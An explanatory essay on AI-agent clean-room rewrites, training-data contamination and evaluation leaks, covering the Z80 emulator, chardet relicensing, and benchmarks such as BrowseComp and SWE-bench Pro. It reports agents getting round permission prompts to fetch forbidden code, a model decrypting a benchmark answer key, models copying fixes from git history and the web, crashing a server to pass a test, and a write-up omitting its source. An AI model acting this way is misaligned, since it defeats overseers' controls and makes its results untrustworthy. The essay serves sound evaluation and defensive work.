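Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, tried most of these steps in February 2026 to build an emulator of the Z80, a 1970s processor used in many home computers. Anthropic had recently described an experiment in which Claude wrote a C compiler with no internet access. Sanfilippo agreed with cutting off the internet and other compilers' code, but not with withholding the processor's documentation. In his view, a writer can have all the published facts and papers it needs and still be working in a clean room.

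antirez began with a file of requirements and rules. One Claude Code session then searched the web for documentation and extracted the useful facts into text files. It could easily have come across other emulators' source code, so he deleted the session. He also supplied test programs. A second session read the files and wrote the emulator, with no guidance from him.

The agent wrote the emulator in 20 to 30 minutes, in about 1,200 lines of C, or 1,800 with comments and blank lines. The emulator passed ZEXDOC and ZEXALL, two programs that test the Z80's instructions in a great many cases. The agent added one class of instructions at a time and fixed bugs as the tests exposed them. antirez takes this as a sign that it was not reproducing a memorised emulator, though the model may still have learned a good deal about emulators in training.

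He then copied the code to a new folder without its version history and gave it to fresh sessions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He told them that the code was probably stolen or too closely inspired by someone else's, and asked them to check it against all the major Z80 emulators. Telling a reviewer to expect theft is sensible, since models tend to agree with what the user seems to believe. Neither agent found evidence of copying. The only similarities they found were standard techniques and features that follow from the Z80's design.

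Most of the barrier consisted of requests.

| Rule | What backed it |
| --- | --- |
| The writer gets none of the reader's context | Enforced: antirez deleted the session and started a new one |
| The reader passes on only facts | Instructed |
| The writer stays off the internet | Instructed, and antirez watched |
| The writer does not search the disk for similar code | Instructed |

An overeager agent could have broken any of the last three rules. There was no gatekeeper either, although antirez published the extracted documents with the code, so anyone can check them for copied passages. Watching the agent is a reasonable substitute for a sandbox when one agent works for half an hour, but it gets much harder over several days with subagents.

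The job was also fairly easy to do in a clean room. The facts describe a chip that has many emulators, so the writer did not have to match the quirks of one protected program. antirez repeated the process for the ZX Spectrum, a home computer built around the Z80. That emulator worked after about ten minutes, but the agent got the timing of cassette loading wrong and needed a lot of help from him. A person who helps in this way also gives the writer information that no gatekeeper checks. If that person has read other emulators' code, they can pass some of it to the writer.

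### chardet 7.0

Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 as a Python version of Mozilla's character-encoding detector. Its licence, the LGPL, lets anyone use the code but requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard has maintained the library since 2012. The LGPL kept it out of Python's standard library in 2015, and he had wanted to replace the licence ever since. In early March 2026 he released version 7.0 under the permissive MIT licence, after rewriting the library with Claude in five days.

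Pilgrim objected within days, and Willison (2026) quotes both sides in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. Pilgrim argued that calling it a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the licensed code. Blanchard agreed that there was no strict separation, but he called the clean room "a means to an end" and said measurements showed that the new code was independent. He added that he had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source and had told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code.

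Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found in the published plans that Claude had consulted at least one file from the old code, `metadata/charsets.py`. Blanchard later went through the transcripts and published a log of every time old source code entered Claude's context.

On the first day, a subagent tried to list all the files in Blanchard's local copy of the old chardet. He refused permission, and the subagent tried again with a different command. The attempts stopped after he moved the empty repository so that it no longer shared a parent folder with the old copy. Blanchard himself also told Claude to read three old files, including the one Willison had noticed, because he had written all or nearly all of them and wanted to reuse their data.

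In the most serious case, two days later, subagents working on backward compatibility used a GitHub tool to fetch `universaldetector.py`, one of the main files of the old version, and read all 567 lines without being asked to. The file contains design patterns that go back to Mozilla's code, although the version history credits Blanchard with 510 of its lines and Pilgrim with 32. Claude had finished the new detection engine before the subagents read the file, so their reading cannot have shaped it.

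These subagents were overeager, much as Anthropic describes. Blanchard had pre-approved only commands for the version-control program git, but git can download a repository. Permission prompts stopped the subagents when they tried to open the local copy, and then another tool fetched the same project from the web. A sandbox with no network and no old copy on the disk would have prevented both. Blanchard writes that he should have set stricter guardrails and had not expected the subagents to look for the old code on their own.

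The roles were not separate either. Blanchard, who had known the old code for more than a decade, wrote the requirements, approved the design and reviewed all of the result, so he was both reader and gatekeeper. He kept better records than antirez, however, who deleted the session in which his reader might have seen other people's code. Blanchard kept and published his transcripts, including the embarrassing parts.

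### Where the dispute stands

Lawyers have been less critical of the rewrite than Linux distributions have. Richard Fontana, a Red Hat employee who co-wrote the current version of the LGPL, commented in a thread that Beasley (2026), a Fedora packager, had started on Fedora's legal mailing list. He was not persuaded that 7.0 was a copy or derivative work of the old versions. Elsewhere he noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected material that survived in it. He did question the MIT licence, because code written almost entirely by AI may not be copyrightable. Meeker, an open-source lawyer, writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that Fontana is probably right about the copyright. She calls the project one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts she has seen.

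Blanchard responded to the point about the MIT licence by switching to 0BSD, which does not require attribution. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 24 March.

Distributions have mostly kept the old version. Beasley said that Fedora could stay on 6.0.0 for quite a while. In July, the Yocto Project, which provides tools for building Linux systems for devices, rejected an upgrade to 7.4.3 proposed in *python3-chardet* (Anavi, 2026). A maintainer pointed out that Debian and Fedora were both avoiding the 7.x releases. The package page for chardet 7.7.0 still carries the claim that the rewritten versions are not derivative of the original code. No court had ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite when Blanchard published his log.

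### What a low similarity score shows

Blanchard's main evidence came from JPlag, a tool that universities use to detect plagiarism. It turns each program into a sequence of tokens that record the kind of statement and leave out names and layout. It looks for long runs of tokens that two programs share, so renaming variables does not hide copying. Between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, it found three matches totalling 47 tokens. Two were ordinary import statements and command-line setup, and the third matched a list of language codes with some unrelated code.

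JPlag reports this overlap as a maximum of 1.30% and an average of 0.04%. The maximum is the more useful figure because it is the share of the smaller program that matches. The average depends heavily on size, and version 6.0.0 has about 293,000 lines against 4,000 in 7.0.0. Since matching 1.30% of the new version produced an average of 0.04%, matching all of it would have produced only about 3%. Blanchard regards 6.0.0 as a derivative work, and the detection code carried over unchanged from 5.2.0, yet his own table gives those two versions an average similarity of only 3.30%, compared with a maximum of 80%.

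Even a low maximum similarity does not show that the writer worked independently. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to translate chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. The similarity would be low, yet most people would say the new code was derived from the old. A rewrite in the same language can also keep the original's ideas and structure while changing nearly every statement.

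Copied code is easy to disguise. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) found that inserting irrelevant code could completely hide plagiarism from detectors with no special defences. Restructuring a program without changing its behaviour also sharply lowered the detectors' similarity scores. AI was less reliable at disguising code, and could only generate whole programs of up to 300 or 400 lines.

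Agents can now rewrite whole projects. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) gave agents six open-source Python projects of roughly 900 to 10,000 lines. The original code stayed in the workspace, so this was not a clean room. They asked three agents to completely redesign each project three times, which produced 54 rewrites. Of these, 42 scored below 25% similarity to the original on JPlag, and 34 of the 42 passed tests that compared their behaviour with the original's. Six scored below 5%, while unrelated rewrites in the study scored as much as 10.5% against each other.

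A score below 5% was still uncommon, so chardet's very low score is some evidence that Claude was not closely following the old code. The evidence would be stronger if scores were stable, but they varied widely when Moumoula and colleagues repeated the same request to the same agent on the same project. This run-to-run variation accounted for 61% of the variance, compared with 14% for the choice of project and under 1% for the choice of agent. In 7 of the 18 combinations of project and agent, the three runs had scores on both sides of the 25% line. A developer who wants a low score can generate several versions and publish the lowest-scoring one, so anyone who relies on a score should ask how many versions the developer generated.

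Moumoula and colleagues looked for subtler traces by checking how many of the original's imported libraries and distinctive details, such as unusual text strings and numbers, appeared in each rewrite. The rewrites kept 54% of the imports and 48% of the details, far more than unrelated projects share. But independent programs that the researchers wrote for the same tasks often shared just as many with the original, and neither measure distinguished the two groups better than chance. A reviewer therefore needs such an independent program for comparison, as the court had in *NEC v. Intel*.

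The comparison should also cover other programs that do the same job. Charset-normalizer's developers complain that some of their main ideas appeared in chardet 7, a rival program, without acknowledgment, including a similarity test with the same algorithm and threshold. Comparing the new chardet only with the old one would not have found this. antirez's reviewers, who searched all the major emulators, had a better chance of catching such borrowing.

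For copyright, the structure of the two programs is better evidence than a token score. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 case about a clean-room rewrite, the court first set aside elements dictated by efficiency or outside constraints and then compared what was left. Blanchard makes a similar comparison. The old chardet ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each keeping its own running score, while version 7 passes the text through a sequence of 12 stages that narrow down the candidates. This is a good answer to Corbet's example, because a straight translation would have kept the parallel detectors. The difference in structure supports the claim that little protected expression survived, but it can't show that the writer never saw the original, and the log shows that Claude did.

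### Enforcing the roles with file permissions

One published tool, clean-room-skill, tries to enforce the separation by having ordinary software check what each agent tries to read or write, regardless of the agent's instructions. Its documentation, *Clean Room Architecture*, states that "prompt instructions alone do not form a boundary." A prompt only influences what a model tries to do. The chardet subagents, for example, tried to open the old code after Blanchard had told Claude not to.

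The rewrite uses separate file areas for the original source, the reader agent's notes and drafts, the approved specifications and reports, the new code, and public reference documents. Each agent runs in its own session with a fixed role. The reader agent can open the source but can write only to the area for notes and drafts. The agents that plan and write the new program can open only the approved documents, the new code, and the public references. Before an agent uses a tool, a small program called a hook checks the request against the agent's role and can refuse it. Other hooks check files after an agent writes them.

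The gatekeeper is an agent that can read the reader's drafts but not the source or the reader's chat history. It removes file paths, private names, copied comments and pseudocode that follows the structure of the original. It may keep names that the new program needs for compatibility if it records a reason. Because it has never seen the source, it can't recognise a copied passage that looks like ordinary prose. A separate scan searches for private names on a list of up to 20,000, which someone with access to the source has to compile.

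The tool also guards against less obvious leaks. The writer could learn what it was rewriting from a folder named after the original, so the tool gives new projects random names and won't start if a folder name resembles the source's. The writer cannot ask the reader's side for help partway through. When it finishes or gets stuck, it files a report, and a manager agent with access to the source checks for gaps. The manager can reply only with abstract descriptions of what is missing, which go into a new round of work. The developer should still limit the number of rounds.

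The writer cannot run general shell commands, because a single command could read any file on the machine. To test its code, the tool lets it run a short list of standard test programs. But the writer also writes the tests, and a test could open the source folder even though the writer's own file tools cannot. The tool can optionally run the tests in a container, a sealed-off environment that does not include the source folders. Anyone relying on the barrier should turn that option on or keep the source on a different machine.

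The hooks also work only if the coding agent's harness calls them. According to the documentation, some harnesses do not call them for every tool, and a tool that triggers no hook is unprotected. The documentation includes a command to check coverage after installation. The safest course is to remove any tool that the hooks miss or the writer does not need, starting with anything that can fetch files from GitHub.

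## Checking what the writer already knows from training

File permissions and sandboxes do not affect what was in the writer's training data. Developers who use someone else's model cannot remove that contamination, but they can choose a model less likely to have it and check the output for signs of it.

### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026 Anthropic published a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust and can build the Linux kernel for three families of processors.

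Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, calls this a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access at any point. But most of the clean-room method was missing, since no reader had written a specification from a protected original and no gatekeeper had checked one. The agents worked from a short brief and a large collection of tests, and they could compare their work with the behaviour of GCC, a widely used open-source compiler. When all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug while compiling Linux, Carlini had the harness compile most of the kernel with GCC and only the remaining files with Claude's compiler, so that a failure could be traced to those files.

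Without internet access, the agents could not fetch other compilers' code the way the chardet subagents had fetched an old file. But the source code of GCC and its main open-source rival, LLVM, has been public for decades. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) writes that both were clearly in the training data and that Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". Lattner, who started LLVM and built its C compiler, Clang, found LLVM terms such as GetElementPtr and Mem2Reg in the new code. The design documents also showed detailed knowledge of both compilers. Other people had pointed to standard headers and utility code that closely resembled existing versions. Lattner, who learned from GCC when building Clang, is not much bothered by any of this.

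A name like GetElementPtr is good evidence of exposure because compiling C doesn't require it. In that respect it resembles the errors Intel found in both versions of the microcode. The name is weaker evidence of translation, since Claude could have learned it from LLVM's manuals. Showing translation would require comparing the functions. The headers come closer to showing copying, but a header that declares standard functions leaves the programmer few choices.

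antirez draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same project. He accepts that a model can reproduce text that appeared very often in its training data if someone prompts it to. In ordinary use, he argues, it combines techniques it knows into new code and does not unpack stored copies. His evidence is the assembler, the part that turns the compiler's output into machine code, which Claude failed to get working properly. Writing an assembler is fairly mechanical, so a model that was unpacking stored compilers should have found it easy.

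This is weak evidence. Carlini writes that the assembler and linker were the last parts Claude started on, so the agents may simply not have finished them. A model may also fail to recall one component but recall others. antirez suggests a better test for his Z80 emulator, though he did not have time to run it. An agent would write another emulator without documentation, and someone would compare the two. If the new version worked, the agent's knowledge of the chip must have come from training. But anyone may use facts about a chip, so somebody would still have to check the code for copied expression.

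Lattner and antirez could both be largely right. A model can know LLVM's design in detail and still write every line without copying. A clean-room developer needs to know how much the training raised the chance of copying.

### Cohen's definition of a clean training method

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, defines this as a comparison between the real model and an imaginary one.

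1. Take a copyrighted work, and delete from the training data everything that stems from it, including copies, adaptations and other derivative works.
2. Imagine training the same kind of model on the data that is left.
3. Give this model to the same user, with the same instructions and background knowledge. How likely is it that the user's finished work will be substantially similar to the deleted work, or to any other copyrighted work that left no trace in the data? If the chance is at most β whichever work is deleted, the user is "β-blameless".
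4. Return to the real model. The training method is "(κ, β)-clean" if every β-blameless user has at most a chance κ of producing something substantially similar to any copyrighted work.

The "user" here is everything outside the model, which for an agent includes the harness, the specification and the person who steers the work. β cannot be zero, because similar works sometimes arise by chance. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could reduce β to between one in a million and one in a billion. Users who want a lower κ have to take more care, which lowers their β.

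The definition covers the whole interaction because an earlier one, near access-freeness, did not. Near access-freeness compares the two models one prompt at a time and limits how much more likely the real model is than the other to give any particular answer. Cohen proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let people copy, in two ways that matter for agents.

If each answer can leak a fraction of a bit about the training data, a user who asks often enough can reconstruct all of it. A coding agent may call its model thousands of times on one project.

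The second is a prompt that contains only a work's unprotected ideas. Cohen constructs a model with a hidden lookup table that returns the original work word for word when given a description of its ideas. A clean-room specification is such a description, so a gatekeeper could approve every line of it and the writer could still respond with the protected program. Cohen calls training methods that permit this "tainted", and proves that the new definition excludes them under a mild assumption. A commercial model that has memorised a much-copied program may behave similarly, though it has no such table.

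### The cost of running the comparison

Only the company that trained a model can run Cohen's comparison in full, and it would have to train a new model for each protected work. It would also have to find every derivative of that work in the training data. For a popular library, that means every fork, translation and bundled copy.

Measuring small chances also takes many runs. To be 95% confident that the chance of a match is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million runs without a match, which would cost $60 billion at the C compiler's price. But a few runs of each model would be enough to show a large difference, and would be the closest equivalent to the engineer in *NEC v. Intel* who had never seen either company's microcode.

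Cohen offers a way to get the guarantee without the comparison. It relies on differential privacy, a family of training methods that add random noise so that no single item in the data can affect the result much. Adding or removing one item changes the chance of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small amount δ. Suppose also that each copyrighted work has left its mark on at most one item. Deleting that work then removes at most one item, so a β-blameless user's chance of copying it from the real model is at most e^ε × β + δ. Adding this up over the N copyrighted works behind the data, and adding β for all the works that left no trace, gives

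κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the multiplier on β is about 30 million. If δ is negligible, a user with a β of one in a billion has at most a 3% chance of copying something. For a β of one in a million, the bound is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Cohen considers the factor N much too pessimistic, since someone writing about one subject is at risk of copying only a few of those works.

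The condition on the data is harder to meet than the arithmetic one. Cohen thinks people could assemble tens of thousands of items that satisfy it, at some expense, but calls a set large enough for pre-training "hopeless". A company could fine-tune a model on the smaller set, but the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data, not what the model had already learned. Also, nobody, including the user, can check that a user is blameless.

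Cohen's proposal for who should pay when copying does happen is easier to apply. The model's provider would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts for both sides could check. The provider would have to keep the data and give the experts access to it.

### Two audits for memorised text

Less demanding audits look for traces of memorisation in a model's output. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reports one of the larger audits of this kind. In its benchmark, agents rebuild an application from what they learn by operating it, and on desktop and Android systems the source code is hidden. To check whether four models had reproduced lines of that code anyway, the researchers removed comments, boilerplate and common syntax, then counted the remaining lines that matched exactly. The median overlap ranged from 0.014% of the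 original's lines on Ubuntu to 0.088% on Windows, and the highest for any program was about 3.2%. In the programs with the most overlap, the researchers found short fragments but no wholesale copying.

These results make large-scale verbatim copying unlikely, but exact matching misses code that has been renamed or restructured, as the researchers acknowledge. The percentages also understate how much of the rebuilt code matches, because they are shares of the original program, and the rebuilt programs were typically only about 17% of the original's size. In a program of that size, an overlap of 3.2% would be nearly a fifth of the new code.

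The audit would miss almost all code translated into another programming language. Among the Ubuntu and macOS rebuilds whose originals used web-based toolkits, 75% switched to the system's native toolkit, which usually means a different language. If Lattner is right that Claude translated LLVM into Rust, a search for identical lines would find almost nothing.

*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to build test systems for chip designs. Most of the designs came from public code on GitHub, but experts wrote new specifications for them. To check for contamination, the researchers tested recall directly by hiding two passages in each of 60 specifications and asking four models to fill them in, with one guess per passage. Only exact matches counted. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recovered none of the 120 passages, and GPT-6.1 Sol recovered the most, with six (5%).

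Low scores were unsurprising because the experts had only recently written the text. The test shows that the models had not memorised the specifications, but not whether they knew the chip designs, which had been public for longer and which the benchmark is meant to hide. Exact matching also misses correct paraphrases.

The method would be more useful to a clean-room developer if it hid passages of the protected original for the model to fill in. Some gaps are easy to guess, so the developer should run the same test on similar code that the model cannot have seen. A model that fills many more gaps in the original than in the other code has almost certainly seen the original. Failure is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because zero successes in 120 attempts is still consistent with a true recovery rate of up to 2.5%, and a model that can't complete a passage on request may still remember how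 the program is organised. The test puts the original's text into the context, so it has to run in a session that shares nothing with the writer's.

### Four ways around exposure

Developers can try to avoid exposure, or set a task on which it would help less or show up in the result.

| Remedy | Could the writer have learned the original in training? | Use in a real rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
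| A model trained before the original existed | No, if the dates are right | Only for originals newer than the model |
| Filtered training data | Through copies the filter missed | Possible, but only for whoever trains the model |
| An invented target | No | None, but useful for measuring ability |
| An altered specification | Yes | None, but it can reveal reliance on memory |

A model trained before the original existed is the best choice where one is available. It suits trade secrets and recent software, but not older software such as a library from 2006. The evidence is easy to explain to a court. The model may still have seen earlier versions of the program or the projects it grew out of, so its training needs to predate the oldest code that survives in the original.

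A model's training cutoff date can be unpublished or misleading. Jozefiak, in *How stale is your AI?*, lists 20 current models as of September 2026, and developers publish a training cutoff for only ten of them. Outsiders can estimate the rest by asking a model about events from different months, as Shankar (2026) does in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*. Shankar also describes how companies train models in stages, first on a vast general collection of text and then on more selective material. A single cutoff date can mislead if a later stage used newer data. For a clean room, the useful date is the last day anything entered the training data at any stage.

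Filtering the training data puts Cohen's first step into practice, and it has the same difficulty with derivatives. A filter that removes a project's official repository will miss the copies inside other programs. A company that trains its own small model could manage this for a few originals. Most developers would have to ask a model provider for a filtered model, which the provider has no reason to make.

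Invented targets avoid the problem of prior knowledge because there is no original to remember. In *RECREATIONWORLD*'s web section, 44 of the 50 sites are synthetic. Such targets don't help someone who wants to replace a particular product, but they provide a baseline. If an agent rebuilds well-known programs much better than invented ones of similar difficulty, some of its success on the well-known ones probably comes from memory.

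A tester could deliberately alter a specification, for example by describing a processor as a Z80 but changing what several instructions do. If the agent's emulator matches the real chip where the two differ, the agent must be drawing on training. A capable model will probably follow the specification, though, and may still use its memory for anything the specification omits. The tester can check for that by leaving out an arbitrary detail, such as a constant that nobody could work out, and seeing whether the agent fills in the right value.

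### Epoch AI's unseen method

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI used the first of these remedies, but it later failed with newer models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether a model could discover a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The test required models that had never seen the SDPO paper and a sandbox without internet access, so that the models could not find it.

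According to Owen and Bye, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 met the first requirement. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch had finished writing up the work. Their more recent training data probably included the paper, and both models showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score of any model, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original paper's result, so a model that has seen a method may still be unable to reproduce it.

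All four models ran in the same sandbox. The barrier failed because the paper had entered the training data, and a sandbox can't block what a model has already learned. Any evaluation that relies on a training cutoff will lose its protection this way, usually within a few model generations.

Astra's score does not show how much the exposure helped, because Astra is also newer and more capable than Sol. Owen and Bye attribute most of the score to memorisation, and their best evidence is that Astra's transcript shows it searching the starting code for "SDPO", a name it had evidently learned in training. Its write-up never mentioned SDPO or said that the method was based on earlier work. A clean-room developer can run the same check with little effort by searching the writer's transcript for names that do not appear in the specification or anything else the writer received. The writer's own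 account of its sources is not a substitute for this search, because the older models' write-ups also barely acknowledged existing methods, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had used them.

Dates alone would not have shown that Sol hadn't seen the SDPO paper in training. Jozefiak lists Sol's training cutoff as 16 February 2026, and the paper came out in January. A paper released a few weeks before the cutoff may or may not be in the training data, and only OpenAI can check.

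### When no record of access exists

Disputes over whether an AI agent was exposed to someone's work are hard to settle without records. Suppose an AI company's agents prove a well-known conjecture. A mathematician outside the company had been working on an unpublished proof by the same method, and had used the company's coding tool while doing so.

The mathematician suspects that the company took up the method after hearing about this work. The company replies that nobody there saw it, and that the mathematician's prompts could not have influenced the model.

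Both sides could be right. People at the company could have heard that a certain approach was working without seeing any of the mathematics. Picking one approach out of eight takes only three bits of information, but such a hint could save most of the search. It would be harmless in a software clean room, where the specification is meant to pass on ideas. But mathematicians give credit for ideas, so the two sides are arguing about the hint itself.

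Checking the proof by computer could show that it is correct, but not where the method came from. A close resemblance between the two proofs would not show the method's origin either, because the problem may have few workable approaches.

An outsider would need a different record to check each possible route. For a hint passed between people, they would need the agents' starting instructions and dated messages showing who chose the approach and when. For the mathematician's prompts, they would need the cutoff date of the model's training data. If that date was before the first relevant prompt, the model cannot have learned from any of the prompts in training. If it was later, someone would have to search the data itself. The company could also repeat the attempt with a model whose training ended before the mathematician's work began, without giving it any hint about the method. If that model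 chose the same approach, the company's account would be much easier to believe. If it didn't, the result would prove little, because an older model might lack the ability.

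## Keeping answers out of an evaluation

A model that never saw an answer in training may still find it during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched old test transcripts for cheating. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model gets information that gives away the solution, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the scoring.

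Information barriers mainly address solution contamination, where an agent gets access to the answers. They are less useful against an agent that exploits flaws in the scoring. In at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's cybersecurity test, an agent succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. A barrier would not have prevented this, because the agent didn't need any secret information. The two problems overlap in the grading code, which often contains the expected answers.

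| Route | How the answer reaches the model | Barrier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The model learned the answer, or a reworded version of it | New or private tasks |
| Task instructions | The instructions describe the solution as well as the problem | A trial by someone who has not seen the solution |
| Web search | The agent finds the answer online | No network, or a list of blocked sites |
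| Files and version history | The test environment contains an answer file or a later version of the code | Removal before the agent starts |
| Grading code | The agent reads the expected results or tampers with the grader | Grading in a separate, fresh environment |

### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

Web search is the hardest route to close when searching is the skill under test. OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Its published answer key is encrypted, which keeps the answers out of ordinary search results, but anyone who looks for the password can find it in the benchmark's public code.

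Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp in two ways. In one, a single agent did all the searching. In the other, a lead agent without search tools started subagents that searched the web and ran code. In March 2026 the company checked the results with an improved detection program and found contaminated answers. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the corrected scores.

| | Single agent | Multiple agents |
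| --- | --- | --- |
| Contaminated cases | 3 (0.24%) | 11 (0.87%) |
| Original score | 83.97% | 86.81% |
| Correction | Marked all 3 wrong | Blocked the leaks and re-ran the 11 questions; 8 were still correct |
| Corrected score | 83.73% | 86.57% |

Both scores fell by 0.24 points because each lost three correct answers, but Anthropic corrected them differently. If it had marked all 11 multi-agent cases wrong, the multi-agent score would have been about 85.9%. Re-running is fairer because a model that found a leaked answer might have solved the question without it. The rate is higher with multiple agents, probably because they search much more of the web.

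In two of the 11 cases, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decoded the answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes the steps in one case. After processing about 30 million tokens (pieces of text) and making hundreds of failed searches, the model began to suspect a test because the question was so oddly specific. It went through known benchmarks, ruling one out after checking 122 of its questions, and sent subagents to look for BrowseComp. It then found the encryption method and password in the benchmark's public code and wrote a program to decode the answers. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and decoded all 1,266 answers.

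The model checked one of the two answers with an ordinary search and submitted the other directly. It tried the same strategy on 16 more questions but failed for technical reasons, such as a file in the wrong format or a site that required a login. In total, it tried to decode the key 18 times, compared with 11 contaminated answers of every kind. The contamination rate was low partly because of luck with file formats, and a slightly better web tool could have raised it.

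Anthropic doesn't treat this as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to avoid the benchmark's answers. This seems right, but it also means the barrier depended on the model not thinking to look for them.

The agents also left traces for one another, because some shopping sites turned their search queries into permanent pages that later agents could find. Such a page can help even if it doesn't contain the answer, since a query may show which clues an earlier agent had pieced together. This is the kind of unintended channel Lampson worried about. Starting each session with an empty context doesn't close it, because the pages are on other people's websites, where the evaluator can't delete them. Every new run may also add more. A search tool that returned only pages from before the first run would exclude them, but it would also exclude everything else published since.

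### Blocking websites and reading transcripts

The usual barrier for a test that needs the web is a list of blocked sites. Anthropic used one for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, and applied it to both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. Another Claude model then read every transcript for signs that the agent had found a page discussing the exam's questions. People checked the cases it flagged and marked the answers wrong in the confirmed ones. A better detector later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

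A list of blocked sites works badly when many sites have copied the questions. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested research agents on six sets of medical questions. They recorded three levels of leak: search results pointing to the benchmark, pages containing the question, and pages containing both question and answer. On MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites and forums have copied widely, the main agent opened a page with the answer for about 24% of the questions. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, opened such pages for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another old set.

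The effect on scores was much smaller, at most 4%. Many of these questions were easy enough for the agent to answer without help, so finding the answer often made no difference to the score. The estimate is rough, because Wang and colleagues compared questions with and without leaks and assumed they were equally hard. An agent may search longer on a hard question and so come across more leaks.

Reading transcripts catches some of what a list misses, but reading a sample is not enough. A reviewer who read 100 of the 1,266 BrowseComp transcripts at random would have had a 60% chance of seeing at least one of the 11 multi-agent cases and a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the three single-agent cases. CAISI recommends AI tools for this reason, but they can also miss cases. Wang and colleagues' detector found 83% of the answer leaks in the one medical set where they could check for missed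 cases.

### Fixes left in a project's history

Coding benchmarks leak answers in a different way, because of how people build them. SWE-bench and its successors use real bugs from public projects. As Epoch AI explains, the model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix. The grader then applies the model's changes, called a patch, and runs tests. Tests that failed because of the bug should now pass, and tests that passed before should still pass.

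Most projects use Git, which stores every saved version of the code. Test builders typically copied a whole project and moved it back to the version before the fix. The agent started from that version, but the later ones remained in the Git history, so it could look through them and copy the fix.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often models looked up the answers in a coding evaluation for Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A reviewing agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without knowing which attempts had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The model had found the fix on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's history in 9%. When Cursor removed the history and blocked most of the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.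 The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Retrieved fixes therefore accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score, but sealing the test lowered the score by only 14. The model could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for a model that had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). In the BrowseComp re-run, the figure was 8 out of 11. The share of answers a model looked up is therefore a poor guide to how much its score is inflated, and the best way to measure the inflation is to repeat the test with the leak closed. Even then, some of the repeated successes may come from memory, since these fixes were public before the models' training.

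Newer models don't always look up more answers. Sealing the test lowered the older Opus 4.6's score by less than one point, which suggests that looking up answers increased steeply between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. But when Dan and colleagues left the network open for the still newer Opus 5, it contacted a code-hosting site in only 32 of 642 attempts. The instructions probably matter a great deal, since Jain reports that telling a model to keep working without stopping increased its attempts to find the answer.

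### Removing the history

The most thorough fix is to remove all Git data. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DEVOPS-GYM*, did this for a benchmark of more than 700 software maintenance tasks in Java and Go, giving agents only the code as it stood when someone reported the problem. They also tested whether models could continue passages from each candidate project, and set a limit of 20% on suspiciously accurate continuations. Only four of the 19 projects in their published results were below 20% for both models tested, which suggests that Git history is much easier to remove than exposure from training.

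Deleting the whole Git history also removes information that programmers use, because old commits (saved versions with a note on what changed) often explain why the code is the way it is. The software company Superconductor keeps the history up to the starting version and removes every later version, along with the pointers that could lead to it, so its agents can still use Git normally. This is closer to real work but easier to get wrong, because Git keeps references to versions in several places. Keeping the history also makes transcripts harder to judge. According to the reviewer instructions in *FrogNano* (2026), the most common source of false alarms is mistaking ordinary reading of past commits for reading the future fix.

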